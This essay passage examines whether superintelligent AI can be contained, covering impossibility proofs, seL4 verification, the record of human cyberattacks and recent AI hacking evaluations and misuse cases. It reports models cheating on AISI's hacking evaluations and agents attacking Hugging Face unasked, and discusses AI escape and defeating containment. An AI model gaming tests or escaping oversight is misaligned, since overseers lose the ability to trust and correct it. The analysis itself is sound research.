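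Alfonseca and colleagues add that we might not recognise a superintelligence when it arrived. They rely on Rice's theorem, a generalisation of Turing's result, which they take to cover any property that some programs have and others lack. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes this, finding that the theorem does not in general rule out deciding whether a machine is intelligent, contained or moral. His criticism does not affect the six steps above, since they don't use Rice's theorem.

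### What the theorem leaves open

A checker can avoid ever approving a harmful program if it may also reject harmless ones. Suppose the online shop's repair agent must submit each change to a checker that rejects anything it can't prove will leave the payroll system alone. Some harmless changes will be rejected, and the agent will have to simplify them. If the agent submits a program built like the one in step 3, the checker can reject it without working out whether P stops. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate solutions are possible, with an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero. All of those errors can be false alarms. Such a checker would not meet their definition of containment, which requires it to allow every harmless action, but most people worried about superintelligence would happily accept the false alarms.

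A limit on memory also matters, because it makes halting decidable in principle. A program with *n* bits of memory and no new input can be in at most 2ⁿ states. If it runs for more steps than that, it must have returned to an earlier state, and it will repeat the same loop forever. A checker can therefore decide whether the program halts by running it and counting the steps. This quickly becomes impractical, because even 300 bits, enough to store about 37 letters, allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Alfonseca and colleagues similarly point out that a problem that is undecidable in general may be decidable at each fixed size, but the difficulty grows without limit as the size increases.

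Time limits are more practical. If the operator stops a program after a million steps, a checker can run an isolated copy for a million steps and see whether it reaches the harmful action. But the checker must know the program's input in advance, and an agent on the internet receives its input as it runs, from a world that the test can't reproduce.

Finally, the theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, whereas engineers usually want to know about one particular program. CSER compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

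### A proof about one program

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program on the computer may use. seL4 is a very small kernel with a machine-checked proof, completed in 2009, that its C code does exactly what its specification describes. The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years of use since then, nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code. Small defects have turned up in the parts the proof doesn't cover. Further proofs show that, in some configurations, the kernel prevents an application from changing data, interfering with other applications or learning their information without authorisation.

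These proofs are about the kernel and hold whatever program runs on it. Engineers who used seL4 to confine an AI agent would need to know that the barrier holds against every program, but they would not need to predict what the agent would do. The halting problem doesn't prevent them from proving that the barrier holds.

The Linux kernel, which runs Android phones and much of the cloud, has more than 40 million lines of code and no such proof. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that in October 2026, OpenAI's agents found 948 distinct flaws in the kernel that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine, at a total cost of about $1.2 million. Even a superintelligence could not find a flaw that isn't there, so the difference between the two kernels should matter more as attackers improve.

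However, the proof depends on assumptions, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists. It assumes that the hardware works and has not been tampered with, that devices able to write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel, and that about 340 lines of low-level assembly code (on ARM chips) are correct. It does not cover about 1,200 lines of the kernel's startup code. The secrecy proof excludes timing channels, in which one program passes information to another by varying how long an operation takes. A cosmic ray that changes a value in memory would also void the guarantee. Heiser (2026), an operating-systems researcher, therefore calls seL4 bug-free "in a strong sense (subject to assumptions)". A very capable attacker would presumably look for weaknesses in the assumptions rather than in the verified code. The proof also does not restrict anything that people have authorised, so an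 agent with permission to send email can still send a harmful one.

Verifying the superintelligence itself would be far harder. Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss formal verification here because it works only on restricted kinds of program and input, and a machine that helped with epidemics or poverty would have to take in the state of the world. Engineers would also need to specify what to prove. A kernel's specification can list exactly which memory each program may change, but nobody has written a comparable specification of "harms no one". Proofs are getting easier to produce. The AI-based system in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a test set drawn from seL4. This would help engineers verify more of the software around an AI system, but they would still have to define "safe".

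### Yampolskiy's wider argument

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a broader case in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that nobody can fully control an advanced AI system, drawing on arguments and evidence from several fields.

One of his arguments is from unpredictability. A person who could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence could make the same decisions, and so would be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can predict all its decisions. This is a fairly convincing argument for unpredictability, but control seldom requires predicting every decision. Someone who can't foresee a chess program's next move can still be sure that it will move its bishops diagonally, because the rules allow nothing else. The proof doesn't establish whether a superintelligence would stay within any such rules,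 which is the question at issue.

Yampolskiy also argues from unexplainability. A fully accurate explanation of a superintelligence's decision might be too complicated for anyone to understand, and an explanation simple enough to understand would leave something out. Its overseers could then approve a plan without understanding the part that mattered. His related argument from unverifiability is that whatever checks the system must itself be checked, and so on without end. The seL4 project faces the same regress, since it assumes that its proof-checking software works. Its developers accept that assumption because they think an error in the software is very unlikely, but this would not meet Yampolskiy's standard of complete certainty.

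Yampolskiy sets that standard because he thinks control would have to last. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the premises behind opinions about AI risk from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. In his interview, Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He said it would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more while the system learned and changed itself. He added that a self-modifying system could store parts of its code elsewhere, where no guarantee about the original program would apply. This is a good argument against verifying a superintelligence once and then leaving it running, but a weaker one against relying on a verified barrier around the system, unless the system can alter the barrier or get people to open it.

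### No guarantee and no control

The published version of Yampolskiy's paper, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled". Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* likewise argues that complete control is unattainable, and defines it as full predictability together with total adherence to safety requirements. By that definition, no airline controls its pilots. People could lack complete control of an AI system and still be able to correct it and switch it off.

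Existing software doesn't meet this standard of proof either. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, yet people reasonably open apps anyway. Banks can't prove that their cashiers are honest, so they count the money, require a second signature for large payments and accept a little theft. Almost nothing people have built, including governments, comes with a guarantee, so the lack of one isn't enough reason to reject a system.

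Yampolskiy replies that people can recover from a failure of cybersecurity, whereas an existential failure allows no second attempt. A bank, for example, can change its procedures after a theft. This is a serious reply, but it shifts the argument from what anyone can prove to how much risk is tolerable.

Suppose the chance of an unrecoverable failure is 1% a year. The chance of getting through a century without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%, and over a long enough period failure becomes almost certain. So Yampolskiy is right that a small constant risk is unacceptable if it continues forever. But if the risk started at 1% and halved every year as people learned more, the total chance of failure over all future time would be only about 2%. None of the impossibility results shows which of these two cases is closer to the truth.

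Low error rates can also mislead when an opponent is looking for the errors. In Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt argues that a superintelligence would exploit any hole in its controls, no matter how small. A checker that wrongly approves one program in a billion is very reliable against programs chosen at random, but much less so against an opponent that can search for one that it wrongly approves and submit it. This seems a better reason for pessimism than the halting problem, although it depends on how many attempts the opponent gets and whether anyone notices the failed ones.

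The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects countermeasures to keep pace with AI threats, as they have with earlier technologies. Koçak and colleagues compared his interview with Yampolskiy's and found that both men regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the present state of the technology. They disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from failures, and a theorem about all possible programs can't settle either question.

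Hunt concludes that if only probabilistic safeguards are possible, frontier development should pause. When he raised the need for near-perfect solutions with Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, Leike answered that nothing in the real world is perfect, only good enough or not good enough. Yampolskiy agrees with Hunt that the available solutions are probabilistic but thinks they may still be better than nothing. He told Hunt that safety research might raise the chance of aligned and controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%. This bleak estimate comes from his judgement of the problem, not from the impossibility proofs, which would hold equally well if the chance were 99%.

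## What does the record of human hackers show?

If theorems can't settle whether people could recover from an attack by a very capable AI system, past attacks by people may be a better guide. No single text sets out the comparison with human hackers in full, but several people who study computer crime each supply a part of it:

1. Attackers have always differed enormously in skill. Schneier contrasts the L0pht hackers, who understood the systems they attacked, with script kiddies, who didn't. In Communications of the ACM's *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks*, Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig draws a similar contrast between Lapsus$, a group that included teenagers, and FIN7, a highly skilled criminal group.
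2. Defenders have always faced some attackers who outclass them. In the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), a US panel of officials and industry experts asked how companies that had fallen to Lapsus$ could expect to hold off crime syndicates and states.
3. Society has absorbed the damage. Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, estimated the losses from 24 major cyber incidents since 1998 and found none that threatened an economy's survival.
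4. An AI system more capable than any human hacker would therefore be a stronger version of a familiar opponent, and familiar defences would keep the damage tolerable.

None of these people draws the conclusion in step 4. Whether it follows depends on why the damage has stayed limited. If human attackers did little harm because they lacked skill, a far more skilled attacker would do far more, but if the harm depended mostly on other things, extra skill might add less than people fear.

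### Five attacks

| Attack | Attackers | Way in | Estimated cost | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet (discovered 2010) | A state team, widely believed to be American and Israeli | USB sticks and four unknown flaws in Windows | About 1,000 Iranian centrifuges | No charges |
| Mirai (2016) | Three men aged about 20, then imitators | Factory-set passwords on cameras and routers | Up to $110 million in lost sales from one outage | Probation and work for the FBI |
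| WannaCry (2017) | North Korean state hackers, according to the US and Britain | A leaked American hacking tool | $4 billion to $8 billion | US charges against three men, but no arrests |
| NotPetya (2017) | Russian military intelligence, according to the US and Britain | An update to Ukrainian tax software, then the same leaked tool and stolen passwords | $10 billion | US charges against six officers, but no arrests |
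| Lapsus$ (2021–22) | Eight to ten known members, some of them teenagers | Tricked employees, bought passwords and hijacked phone numbers | Nearly $10 million | A hospital order for one and a youth order for another |

These cost estimates are rough and measure different things. The $10 billion for NotPetya is a White House estimate, and Johansmeyer reports that RAND, a research institute, gave a range of $3 billion to $57 billion. For WannaCry, he uses $4 billion from the analytics firm Cyence, while the American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* cites about $8 billion. The Mirai figure covers a single day and, according to Slashdot, was given to CNN by the chief executive of Dynatrace, a website-monitoring company. The figure for Lapsus$ is the cost to its victims reported in a BBC story, which Dissent (2023) quotes in *Lapsus$: GTA 6 hacker Arion Kurtaj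 sentenced to secure hospital*. Even so, NotPetya cost about a thousand times as much as Lapsus$, a difference too large to be explained by errors in the estimates.

### Did the damage depend on skill?

Mirai required little skill for what it achieved. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues reconstructed how it worked. The program contacted internet addresses more or less at random, looking for devices that accepted remote logins. When it found one, it tried ten username and password combinations from a list of 62, many of them factory defaults for particular cameras and routers. If one worked, a second program logged in and installed the malware, and the device began searching for more devices. Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak. Its operators could order them all to send traffic to one website until it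 stopped responding. Antonakakis and colleagues concluded that novice techniques could threaten even some of the best-defended targets.

The three men who wrote Mirai were more skilled than novices. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Hackers’ Cooperation with FBI Leads to Substantial Assistance in Other Complex Cybercrime* credits them with looking for undisclosed flaws as well as known ones. But in September 2016 one of them posted the code on a criminal forum, which allowed people who could not have written it to use it.

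Three weeks later, a group that included a minor used a variant to try to knock Sony's PlayStation Network offline. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Individual Pleads Guilty to Participating in Internet-of-Things Cyberattack in 2016*, the attack hit Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and made Twitter, Netflix, Amazon and PayPal unreachable or unreliable for several hours. Sony estimated its loss at about $2.7 million in net revenue. The disruption spread far beyond the gaming network the attackers were targeting because so many companies relied on Dyn.

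Older cases also fit poorly with the idea that damage rises with skill. A student in the Philippines wrote ILOVEYOU, an email worm that spread in 2000 when people opened an attachment. Johansmeyer puts its cost at $15 billion, more than the White House estimate for NotPetya even before adjusting for inflation. States employ many of the best hackers, but in *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes*, Johansmeyer puts the total for their attacks at only $40 billion over 26 years, a small fraction of his total for all 24 incidents.

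One of those incidents had no attacker. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Johansmeyer puts the loss at $1.7 billion, far more than the reported cost of Lapsus$. A mistake could do this much damage, without skill or bad intentions, because many organisations had given the same software deep access to their machines. WannaCry and NotPetya exploited a similar dependence on Windows. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw two months before WannaCry, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

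Stuxnet is the clearest case in which skill was essential. Its target, the Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz, kept its control systems off the internet, so the malware had to get in on portable drives. It then changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. Ersin Uzun, a security researcher quoted by Communications of the ACM, says that attacks on industrial control systems require deep knowledge of the particular site. An unskilled attacker could not have done this with the tools of 2010. Expert skill made it possible to attack a protected target, but it did not by itself make the damage widespread.

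Much of the difference in damage between Stuxnet and NotPetya came from their makers' intent. Expert teams built both, and both spread to computers the teams had no interest in. Stuxnet checked for the arrangement of equipment used at Natanz and left other machines largely unharmed. NotPetya was aimed mainly at Ukraine, but it spread to at least 65 countries and destroyed data on almost any vulnerable computer it reached.

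Intent also helps explain why Lapsus$ did so little damage. The group broke into dozens of well-known companies and government agencies, and sometimes seemed to want only attention. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that it demanded payments but rarely followed up. People who wanted to destroy those companies' systems could have done much more harm with the same access. The limited damage is therefore poor evidence that the companies' defences contained the intruders.

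So the size of the damage depended mainly on how many victims shared a weak point and whether the attacker cared about limiting the harm. This lends some support to critics of the superintelligence argument, because people can remove weak points and reduce their dependence on a single supplier without matching an attacker's intelligence. But finding shared weak points takes skill. Mirai's creators found one in cheap cameras, and the 948 Linux flaws that OpenAI's agents found in 2026 suggest many remain in more important software.

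### What worked against better attackers

Lapsus$ did not always succeed. Many companies protected accounts by sending a one-time code to the employee's phone, and the attackers got around this by using persuasion or bribery to take control of the phone number. Companies that used an authentication app or a physical token instead were especially resilient, as were those that quickly detected suspicious account activity. Some victims also limited the damage by following a prepared response plan and coordinating on separate channels the intruders couldn't read.

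A reader commenting on Schneier on Security argues that even if there are vastly more script kiddies than before, a given defence will stop either all of these weak attackers or none of them. This is roughly true when they all use the same tools. It is less true of an expert team, which will look for another way in, as Stuxnet's makers did when they could not reach Natanz through the internet.

Defenders have also been slow to close holes they know about. Mirai's list of passwords has been public since 2016. In November of that year, a variant that attacked home routers took more than 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers offline. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* cites figures from the internet company Cloudflare showing that Mirai-based traffic was still the third most common type of network-layer flooding attack in early 2025. Owners of infected cameras have little reason to fix them, because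 most of the harm falls on other people.

Companies that suffer the harm can react faster. CIO Dive reports that, in an analysis of 178,000 internet domains that used Dyn, about 8% dropped the company immediately after the attack. Leaving may have been good for those customers, but moving to another large supplier would not remove the shared weak point.

### Ability without training

The gap Schneier sees between skill and ability is fairly new, because for most of history a person who wanted to do something difficult had to learn how. Script kiddies could only run programs that an expert had already written, but AI models can also carry out tasks that nobody has written a program for.

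Schneier also claims that training instils restraint as well as skill. Any doctor could explain how to poison someone without leaving a trace, and any bridge engineer knows where to place explosives. Murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are still rare, and he thinks this is because their long training also teaches a moral code. People who get the ability from a machine skip that training. He doubts that AI companies can prevent this by making their models refuse harmful requests, since people can run unrestricted models on their own computers. Developers also cannot simply remove the dangerous knowledge, because a model needs that knowledge to repair flaws.

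Another of Schneier's readers suggests that training selects people more than it improves them. Medical schools fail students who seem dangerous, and someone with poor impulse control will struggle to behave well for ten years. If this is right, the moral lessons matter less than Schneier supposes, but a capable AI model would still let people bypass the selection.

Arion Kurtaj, a leading member of Lapsus$, is an example of what worries Schneier. The City of London Police say he kept hacking after officers arrested him and seized his devices and a court granted him bail. While on bail, he broke into the games company Rockstar using an Amazon Fire Stick and a smartphone, according to Communications of the ACM's *Autistic Teen/Elite Cybercriminal Sentenced to Life in a Secure Hospital*. Doctors found him unfit to stand trial, and a judge sent him to a secure hospital indefinitely.

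NotPetya is a problem for the theory. If the American charges are correct, professionally trained military officers created it and did far more damage than Kurtaj. Training can teach people to follow orders as well as to avoid harm. In the five cases above, people working for states caused nearly all the financial losses. When states hold back, fear of retaliation may explain their restraint better than professional ethics does.

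Schneier's argument is mainly about misuse. An AI agent pursuing its own goals would not need an unskilled person to direct it. Any restraint would have to come from its training, and Thorstad disagrees with Bengio and colleagues about whether present methods can reliably produce such restraint.

### How much has society absorbed?

Johansmeyer's 24 incidents add up to about $356 billion in 2025 dollars. He compares this with natural disasters, which cost $320 billion in 2024. In the slides for *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* (Johansmeyer, 2026), the disaster figure for the same year is $636 billion. Depending on the figure used, one year of natural disasters cost about as much as a quarter-century of major cyber incidents or considerably more.

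The cyber losses also fell over time. About 82% of them came from incidents between 1998 and 2004, and no incident since 2009 has reached the average of $14.8 billion. Johansmeyer concludes that governments should put more effort into resilience and recovery, since some attacks will always succeed and much of their cost comes from how long systems stay down.

Johansmeyer's figures are less certain than their decimal places suggest, as he readily admits. For the Chernobyl virus of 1998, he had a range from $250 million to "several billion" and chose $1 billion. The three largest incidents, SoBig, MyDoom and Klez, make up about half of the total, and he chose their figures largely because they agreed with estimates from Mi2g, a firm that critics accused of spreading fear. If Mi2g exaggerated, the true total is even smaller, which supports his argument that society can absorb such losses, but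 losses would also have fallen less since 2004 than his figures show. Johansmeyer has a professional interest too, since he is a reinsurance broker who argues that exaggerated fears keep money out of cyber insurance, though he publishes enough of the underlying estimates for others to check his choices.

The total includes only incidents that cost at least $800 million and affected many victims, so it leaves out Lapsus$, very large attacks on single companies, most fraud and the theft of military secrets. An International Monetary Fund analysis described in Blueprint's *Rising cyber threats pose serious concerns for financial stability* found that extreme losses had more than quadrupled since 2017, to $2.5 billion. That analysis covers losses large enough to threaten a company's funding or solvency, so it can be right even if incidents that hit many victims at once have become less costly.

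A larger difficulty is that 27 years is a short time to watch for rare disasters. If the chance of a society-changing attack had been 2% in each of those years, the chance of seeing none would have been 0.98²⁷, or about 58%. The absence of such an attack is therefore good evidence against a risk of 20% a year but weak evidence against a risk of 2%. WannaCry might also have been much worse. The American Academy of Actuaries asks what would have happened if it had spread a bit faster or hit the core infrastructure of several sectors. A British researcher noticed an unregistered web address in the code and registered it, which happened to switch the worm off.

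Lloyd's of London modelled one such worse case, an attack on the global financial system that would cost $3.5 trillion over five years. Johansmeyer puts little trust in this estimate because it extrapolates so far beyond anything on record. He is right that it is speculative, but the record is too short to rule out a loss that large.

### Would many more attacks be an existential threat?

If AI tools let criminals attack on a much larger scale and the damage reached $1 trillion a year, each year's damage would be nearly three times Johansmeyer's total for the whole period. That would cause great hardship but would fall far short of human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

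Losses also might not stay so high. Technology companies worth trillions of dollars would lose much of their value if ordinary security stopped working, so they would spend heavily to restore security. They can use AI to search their own software for flaws before releasing it, and a company that spends $100 million on this will probably find most of the flaws that a criminal would find for $10 million. Many organisations have neglected cheap precautions because attacks haven't yet cost them enough to justify the trouble. Most criminals also attack separately, whenever they have something that works, which gives defenders time to adapt. An attacker who saved up many flaws and used them all on the same day would do far more damage.

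This is a fairly strong case against the idea that a great many ordinary cyberattacks would add up to an existential disaster. It is weaker on timing, because flaws can remain unrepaired after they are found, as the long life of Mirai shows. It also does not cover an AI system that escapes and acts on its own goals, or a state that uses superior hacking to dominate its rivals. Those dangers involve a patient and coordinated attacker, while the argument depends on most attackers being neither patient nor coordinated.

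### Human attackers needed the society they attacked

People carried out all the deliberate attacks in this record, and police can find and arrest people. The people who created Mirai each received five years' probation and 2,500 hours of community service, and had to pay $127,000 in restitution and keep helping the FBI. North Korean and Russian officers are harder to arrest, but their governments still have to consider how other states might respond. Prison might not deter an AI agent, which might also be able to run in many places at once.

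Human attackers also had reasons to leave the world working. An extortionist needs victims who can pay and a currency that holds its value. A spy needs the other side to keep producing secrets. Lapsus$ wanted an audience, and polled its followers on Telegram about whom to attack next. Even a government that launches a destructive worm depends on world trade, and NotPetya's spread beyond Ukraine embarrassed the government behind it, though it also served as a weapon. These interests may partly explain why losses over the past quarter-century were moderate. If so, we can't infer from those losses how much damage defences would have prevented against attackers without such interests.

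No attacker outclassed every defender at once, either. Hospitals were no match for the makers of WannaCry, but a researcher stopped the worm. Two of the world's most capable intelligence services probably built Stuxnet, yet private analysts worked out its target within months of its discovery. Outmatched defenders could get help from people skilled enough to counter the attacker, but no one would be skilled enough to counter a system that met Aguirre's definition of superintelligence.

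## How do today's AI agents compare with human hackers?

Today's AI agents fall well short of Aguirre's definition, but the best of them can do work that used to require an expert hacker. The strongest evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which in December 2026 published results from its hardest hacking test. The test network, Zero Energy, imitates the computers of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. A US security company helped AISI build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted route for the attacker to find.

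AISI gave each model a single objective, to gain administrator control of the network's research section, and no advice on how to achieve it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier test networks.

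Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months on Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Even at the median price, $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts.

### What the test left out

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them. A Windows protection for stored passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked the latest security updates.

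A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems directly, when they should have had to break into the company's outer machines first. They still had no login details, but they effectively started inside the network. The results are therefore good evidence that the models can take over a network from within, but much weaker evidence that they can get into one. Repeating the test 12 times doesn't fix this, because every run used the same misconfigured network.

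AISI thinks that bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could also improve the models' results, which it called "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. He thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He also warned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

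Zero Energy's lack of a security team is its most important gap for a comparison with human hackers. Some of the companies that resisted Lapsus$ did so by quickly noticing suspicious activity. An intruder who needs 15 hours gives defenders that long to notice, and an expert human team works hard to stay hidden. Without defenders, Zero Energy couldn't show whether the Astra models are good at avoiding detection.

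### From beginner to expert in three years

In 2023, the best models completed fewer than 9% of the AI Security Institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks. By 2025 they completed about half, and a model finished an expert-level task for the first time, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

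Two other results from 2025 attracted wide attention. An automated system from the company XBOW reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform where companies pay people to report flaws. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the competing teams' systems found 54 planted flaws in open-source software and repaired 43 of them. These results, now dated, showed that AI could find flaws in individual programs and websites, which is only one part of taking over a company's network.

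In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to carry out a whole attack in AISI's tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16. It also succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks. However, The Last Ones was small and weakly defended, and Mythos Preview failed on a second network that simulated an industrial site. It got stuck in the site's ordinary office computers, so the test showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

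OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish The Last Ones that spring. It took 10 minutes and 22 seconds on one task that involved working out how a program functioned without its source code, according to Digital Today. AISI thought a human expert might need about 12 hours.

Then, in about eight months, the best result went from three successes in ten on a weak network to success every time on a hardened one. AISI has repeatedly underestimated how fast models would improve. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the hacking tasks a model could reliably complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then exceeded that trend too.

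Individual scores deserve some caution, because AISI said in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Some models may have reached the right answer without the skill the task was supposed to measure.

### Where they are on the scale

The Astra models count as expert hackers because they can find new flaws and build new tools. They built tools during AISI's test. When OpenAI tested Astra on recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, the model also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

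Experts vary a great deal, though, and the best human teams may still be ahead on the hardest problems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results from a test in which models had to find new flaws in real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra improved a lot on the older model but solved none of the elite challenges. The difficulty ratings are only a rough guide, since both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Similarly, the older Mythos Preview found 271 flaws in one version of Mozilla's Firefox browser, but Mozilla's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, said that an elite human researcher could have found any of them.

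The most capable agents seem to have reached expert level, though they don't clearly exceed the best human hackers in depth of skill. They are already much faster and probably cheaper. No human expert can do a day's work in ten minutes, and a government that wants a hundred more experts has to spend years training them, while someone with access to a capable model can start a hundred more copies the same afternoon.

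### People who direct AI agents

AI can change hacking by giving an unskilled person expert abilities or by hacking on its own. AISI tested the Astra models working alone and did not measure how much they would help a human attacker. Evidence about that kind of help comes mostly from real crimes.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one French-speaking activist who used its Claude models in the spring of 2026 to attack European political parties, news organisations and think tanks. With Claude's help, the activist developed an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program that runs many websites, and used it successfully against at least four victims. The activist also took about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns, including information about people's political opinions. The activist used stolen API keys, the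 codes that identify a paying customer, so other people paid for the AI.

Anthropic says that in this case AI turned a low-level activist into an advanced threat. That may be right, but Anthropic doesn't establish what the activist could have done without AI. Its account of criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment, is better evidence that AI lets people carry out attacks they don't understand. These criminals often didn't understand the systems they were stealing from and left the details to the AI. In one case, they collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

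AI agents also helped skilled attackers. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking espionage operation, apparently linked to the state, that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its agents checked whether security products could detect its malicious software and rewrote the software whenever it was detected. Human operators intervened mainly to adjust the process. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes an earlier case, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against roughly 30 targets in 2025 and succeeded against only a handful.

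CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* overstates the 2026 findings by summarising them as the end of state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. If AI helps both groups, lone criminals can become much more dangerous while state hackers stay ahead. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases and can see only what its own customers do. But none of these attackers used its most capable models, so the cases may understate what attackers could do with better ones.

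Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The share of medium- and high-risk attackers rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, according to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026). Anthropic included only accounts with enough detail to assess, so these percentages may not hold for attackers in general.

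Unskilled hackers can now use AI to carry out attacks without Claude. ARTEX, a free program released in July 2026, uses a language model to plan and carry out intrusions. Its creator said it was for authorised security tests. By November, the FBI was warning that it let people with minimal expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and that some had gained privileged access in under three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. Most of the attackers ran it with cheap Chinese models that showed no sign of refusing. The creator removed the original in October, but copies are still spreading, much as Mirai's code did.

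State hackers apparently use it too. US officials think hackers linked to China used ARTEX in recent breaches of government systems, including some at the FBI and CIA, according to a New York Times story summarised in Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*. According to the same story, such tools mostly bombard their targets with attempts to exploit known, unpatched flaws. This evidently works, though it is much less impressive than what the Astra models did in Zero Energy.

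In all these cases, people chose the victims and wanted the results. These cases are examples of misuse, even where an agent did nearly all the work, and arresting those people would end the operation. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was different because nobody had asked the agents to attack the company.

### Will the same tools help defenders more?

In response to such worries, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor points out that earlier tools for finding flaws also caused alarm but ended up helping defenders more than attackers. His example is the fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of unusual inputs into other software to see whether it breaks. Anthropic makes the same comparison, acknowledging that fuzzers helped attackers but saying they are now essential for securing open-source software. It expects language models to help defenders more too, but only "eventually", after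 a period of adjustment.

One good reason to expect this is that a defender who finds and fixes a flaw denies it to attackers forever, as *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* points out. An attacker has to find a flaw that the defender missed. Software companies also usually get the best models first. AISI found that leading open models, which anyone can download and run without safeguards, were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking. Haigh expects open models to match Astra during 2027, so defenders have some time to use Astra-level models before most criminals can.

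AI agents are finding flaws quickly. Besides Mozilla's 271, there are the 948 Linux flaws that OpenAI's agents found for about $1,300 each. Checking many reports takes a lot of work, since a person may have to investigate each false alarm, but this is getting easier. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found that Mythos Preview produced clearer reports with fewer doubtful findings and could often demonstrate that a flaw was real.

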